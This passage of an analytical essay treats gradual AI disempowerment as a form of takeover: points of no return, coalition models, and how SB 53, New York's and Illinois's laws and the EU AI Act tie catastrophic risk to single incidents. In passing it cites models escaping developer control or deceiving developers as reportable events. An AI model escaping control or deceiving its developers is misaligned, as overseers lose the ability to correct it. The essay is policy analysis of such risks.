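Real countries are not equally powerful, so it also matters which of them join. Doyen and Pereau (2009), in *Sustainable coalitions in the commons*, calculate viability kernels for groups of fishers who share a stock. The fishers have different costs, and each makes a profit only if the stock is above a certain level. Fishers outside a group fish whenever they wouldn't lose money by it, and the group has to protect the stock and its own profits whatever the outsiders do.

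Suppose three fishers break even at stocks of 20, 30 and 40 tonnes. All three together can sustain any stock above 20 tonnes. The two with the lowest costs can sustain only stocks between 20 and 40 tonnes, where the third has no reason to fish, and the lowest-cost fisher alone only those between 20 and 30. A group without the lowest-cost fisher can't sustain any stock, because that fisher could profitably reduce it until the others lost money. Doyen and Pereau call this fisher a veto player.

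An agreement to slow AI might work similarly if one country could keep developing it at a profit after everyone else had stopped. If that country didn't join, the other nine might never have been able to succeed, so they would have no point of no return to miss. The comparison is limited because countries, unlike the fishers in the model, can pressure outsiders with sanctions or export controls.

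Assumptions about cooperation are also assumptions about what people will want. A comment on *AI timelines and points of no return* discusses a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still turn AI systems off but lack the geopolitical will to do it. The commenter objects that political will comes and goes, so its absence can't be a point of no return. This is right if the will returns in time. If the ten blocs have no interest in reform in year 5 but agree in year 9, they succeed, whereas if they agree in year 13, they fail even though everyone is then willing.

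A soft point of no return therefore makes sense only as a prediction that enough political will won't return in time. That prediction is probabilistic, so someone has to decide how small a chance counts as none. Aengenheyster and colleagues make a similar choice when they set the chance of success they require, but they can estimate the actual chance by running a climate model many times. Nobody has a comparably tested model for predicting whether ten blocs will sign a treaty.

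### Knowing that the point has passed

People could have very little influence without having passed the point of no return. Sienicki and Sienicki say that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and realistic means of restoring it are permanently absent. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control is enough. They use "influence" to mean a practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the rules that govern AI, which doesn't require people to supervise everything that AI does.

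In their framework, having little influence now doesn't prove that the loss is permanent, and neither does a low estimated chance of keeping or regaining influence. They also warn that failing to recover from a collapse by a particular date doesn't show that recovery is impossible, and the same goes for lost influence. An investigator would need evidence about why the means of recovery will stay unavailable.

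This makes it much easier to show that the point has not passed than that it has. If people regain their influence in year 60, they could still have done so in year 40, at least by the means they later used. A failed attempt shows much less. The general strike that failed in year 28 of the forty-year decline showed only that one strike, organised in one way, didn't work. An election, a mutiny by technicians or an agreement between governments might still have succeeded.

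An investigator could ask what blocks each of these means. Elections might fail because officials no longer carry out the winners' policies, for example, and cutting the power to data centres might fail because that would also stop hospitals and food supplies. The answers could make a strong case that people had no way back at the time. Permanence is a larger claim, because it also covers means that nobody has invented yet. The climate calculations changed when researchers added carbon removal to the list, and a future invention could change the list for AI as well.

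The word "realistic" is meant to make the standard possible to meet, but it has no agreed meaning. Two people could agree that the chance of escaping the dictatorship in Greaves's example is 1%, but disagree about whether a revolt is realistic, and therefore about whether permanent disempowerment has occurred.

Aengenheyster and colleagues expect people to recognise the crossing of a climate threshold only in hindsight, after averaging over long periods, and they treat this as a reason for more caution beforehand. Hindsight could be less reliable with AI, because people might depend on AI systems for the records and the analysis.

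If people wrongly believe they can't recover their influence, they may stop trying and make the loss permanent, which is worse than the effort they would waste by wrongly believing they can. So there is seldom much reason to announce that the point of no return has passed, even when it probably has. The ten blocs in year 9 need only estimate how many would join and how quickly their reforms would work. They would lose very little if that estimate were too cautious by a year.

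## Laws and monitoring built around a single incident

Lawmakers in the United States have mostly planned for sudden AI catastrophes. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, was the country's first enforceable set of rules for the most advanced AI models, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* It requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

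AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

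- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escaping the control of its developer or user

### Sixty deaths and six hundred

Suppose a model gives someone expert help in making a nerve agent, and the attack kills 60 people at a railway station. The risk of such an attack is a catastrophic risk under SB 53 if the developer could have foreseen it. If the attacker used ordinary explosives instead, the risk would probably fall outside the definition, which doesn't list advice about explosives.

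Now suppose hospitals use advanced models to suggest drug doses, and 600 patients die over three years from unrelated mistakes. Ten times as many people have died, but no incident has killed more than one or two of them, so the definition doesn't cover the risk. It probably wouldn't cover it even if all 600 died in one afternoon, because mistaken doses aren't on the list.

Theft is on the list, so it shows the effect of the single-incident limit more clearly. If an AI agent acting without oversight stole $2 million from each of 600 companies, the total would be $1.2 billion. Whether the law covers that risk depends on whether the thefts count as one incident or 600, and the law doesn't define "incident."

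The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes an earlier, broader draft that referred to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and set a threshold of more than 100 victims. By the time of the committee's September analysis, legislators had halved the threshold and removed the scheme and the course of conduct. The September analysis lists the narrowing of various definitions among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Even the July wording would not have covered the hospital deaths, since unrelated mistakes are not a scheme.

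SB 53 does require reports of some smaller events. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is hurt, the developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. From January 2027, the office must compile anonymised information about these reports every year. The hospital deaths probably wouldn't be included, because a model that gives a doctor a wrong answer hasn't obviously escaped anyone's control. The law also doesn't require anyone to act if many incidents are reported.

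### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, have the same limit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word. So does a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) that predates its final passage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted Illinois law closely follows the other two states' definitions.

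Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing her state's bill with text nearly identical to California's, and that legislators then negotiated a few changes to strengthen it. Three states now use the single-incident wording, but since New York's text was modeled on California's, this is weak evidence that each legislature considered slow harm and decided to leave it out.

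The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" instead. The definition, as quoted by Emergo by UL, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, covers risks specific to the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models. These risks must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", among other things. They must also be able to spread widely from the model to the products and services that depend on it. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't mention incidents. It neither mentions nor excludes compounding or cascading effects.

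If one model had a flaw that led to wrong doses in hundreds of hospitals, the risk could qualify even if the patients died one at a time. Unrelated mistakes by forty companies' models would be harder to include, because each company assesses the risks from its own model and would find, on average, 15 deaths. In practice, then, the EU rules come close to covering only harm from a single model, though they don't require a single incident.

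Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, as its chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes several measures that suit slow harm better than the American laws do. Companies that sign are supposed to consider how quickly people are adopting their models when they identify risks, and to keep monitoring the models after release. They also run lighter tests at "trigger points", which can be dates, amounts of computing power or levels of user access. A company could therefore have to re-examine a model because it had gained 100 million users, even if there had been no accident.

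Samwald and colleagues also want companies to keep records before anything goes wrong, because by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the information that might explain it may be scattered, lost or overwritten. These records would help investigators trace an incident back through its causes, but the investigators would still need an incident to start from. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

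| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the harm come from one incident? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same | No number, but a "significant impact" on the EU market |
| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

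### What company safety frameworks have to cover

The major AI companies were already publishing safety frameworks describing how they would manage the dangers of more capable models when SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. The law defines a framework as a set of procedures for dealing with catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk and how it will respond to critical safety incidents. A company can therefore comply without considering unemployment, dependence on AI, or the combined effect of its own models and its competitors'.

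Companies can still consider these things voluntarily. But New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million the first time it fails to comply with its own framework, so companies have some reason not to promise more than the law requires. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but they will check compliance with much the same requirements.

Capability thresholds would be a poor guide to slow harm because they are based on what one model can do. A model that drafts regulations well has the same capabilities whether one ministry uses it or every ministry does. The effect on human influence depends much more on how many ministries use it and whether they could manage without it.

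Incident reporting has a similar gap. Under the state laws, a developer must report events such as an injury after a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. If officials gradually stop reading the regulations a model drafts for them, the developer has no such event to report.

### Why lawmakers prefer incidents

Rules about incidents are much easier to administer because investigators can usually establish whether an attack happened, how many people it killed and which model the attackers used. Brookings argues that California's standard turns abstract debates about safety into "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate".

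The duties also start at a definite point. In New York, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Such a deadline would not work for a gradual change, such as elections coming to matter less, because there is no clear moment from which to count the 72 hours.

Responsibility is easier to assign too, though the state laws don't insist on one culprit. They ask whether a model would "materially contribute" to the harm, which is less demanding than the but-for test. If two companies' models each gave an attacker enough help to make the same weapon, removing either model would have changed nothing, but both would probably have contributed materially. The word "single" restricts the number of incidents, not the number of developers who can share responsibility for one. (New York's law leaves a large developer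 free to argue that another person or factor was responsible.)

California's legislators had a further reason for a narrow definition. An expert group convened by the governor had recommended focusing on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what older technology already posed. The September analysis gives the example of a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas an advanced model could combine that information and guide the person in making a new one. Marginal risk is harder to show for slow harms, because machines were replacing workers and propaganda was damaging elections long before these models existed.

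### Harm that nobody adds up

The main drawback is that harm from separate incidents is never added together. Twenty attacks that each killed 40 people would leave 800 dead without any of them reaching the limit. The financial limit works the same way, and the California and New York laws don't count a fall in share prices as property damage. A repeat of the 2010 Flash Crash would not qualify on the basis of its share losses, even if AI systems had caused it.

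The committee's September analysis discusses slower harms, including systemic risks from widespread dependence on a few models, and calls the potential implications for jobs, inequality, democracy and human rights "profound". But the definition covers these harms only if they involve deaths, injuries or property damage from a qualifying incident.

In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, the definition would probably cover the cyberattack on the power grids, at least if an AI system carried it out without human oversight. It would not cover the propaganda, unemployment and surveillance that had left society unable to recover, so regulators would monitor for the trigger while most of the stresses built up outside their remit.

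The forty-year decline would include no incident of the kind these laws and monitoring systems cover. Firms and ministries hand over their work to AI legally, and the decline need not cause any deaths. The state laws also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so they would not apply to a federal department that gave AI control of its budget.

Incident rules are still worth keeping, since a catastrophe could well be sudden. Other laws also apply to smaller harms. The families of the hospital patients might be able to sue, for example, but courts would normally consider each death separately, and nobody would be responsible for noticing that there had been 600. Adding slow harms to the definition of catastrophic risk probably wouldn't solve this, because one developer can't foresee or control what ten thousand firms will do with many different models. It seems better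 to make someone other than the developer responsible for adding up these harms.

### Central oversight and sector monitors

Kasirzadeh proposes a similar division of work. For decisive risks, she recommends central control like the system for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. She thinks oversight has to be unified because a superintelligence could affect every part of society very quickly.

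For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data about emerging patterns. She compares them to financial regulators, who watch for dangers to the whole financial system as well as to individual banks. The two kinds of oversight would work together, and governments could build on institutions they already have. She hopes this would also reduce "the risk fragmentation problem", in which specialists in social harms and specialists in catastrophes use different categories and methods, so risks can build up unnoticed between their fields.

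Suppose that 70% of a country's hospitals, 60% of its banks and 80% of its electricity companies come to depend on the same AI model. Each sector's regulator might accept this, assuming that the other sectors would keep working during a failure. The hospital regulator, for instance, assumes that hospitals would still have electricity. The regulators would have to compare their figures to see that one fault could disrupt all three sectors at once.

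The comparison with finance makes the proposal sound easier than it is. Banks record their loans and losses in money, so a regulator can add them up. A fall in trust, a rise in unemployment and a hospital's dependence on one model have no common unit. Financial regulators also had many earlier crises to learn from and still failed to prevent the one in 2008.

### Acting without a known threshold

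Kasirzadeh wants the monitors to detect when accumulated disruptions approach critical thresholds. Monitoring could help even while those thresholds are unknown. Bank regulators, for example, can make banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast, without knowing exactly how much lending would cause a crisis.

An AI monitor could respond to fast change in the same way. If the share of welfare decisions made by AI doubled in a year, the monitor could require a pause while officials checked that they could still review and reverse those decisions. It could also respond to dependence on one supplier by requiring hospitals and banks to keep a second supplier available.

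Monitors could also test recovery directly. Suppose every hospital had to work without AI for one day a year. If the average time to restore normal service rose from two hours to nine over five years, monitors would know that hospitals were becoming less resilient, though not how close they were to failing. Someone would still have to set a limit on recovery time, and that limit, like a speed limit, would be partly arbitrary.

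Such measures are easiest to justify when they are cheap. A second supplier protects against ordinary faults, so it is worth having whether or not society is near a threshold. Stopping automation across a whole industry would cost far more, and opponents could reasonably ask for evidence that the danger was close.

Hospitals could pass every such test while doctors and patients lost any real say in how the hospitals were run. Detecting that loss would require measuring human influence separately.

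No network like the one Kasirzadeh describes seems to be operating yet. New York may come closest on paper, because the office that will administer its RAISE Act is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can share incident reports with other agencies, and from 2028 its yearly reports can recommend changes to the law. But it will mostly hear from AI developers about their own models, not from hospitals, schools and employers about what happened after they adopted AI.
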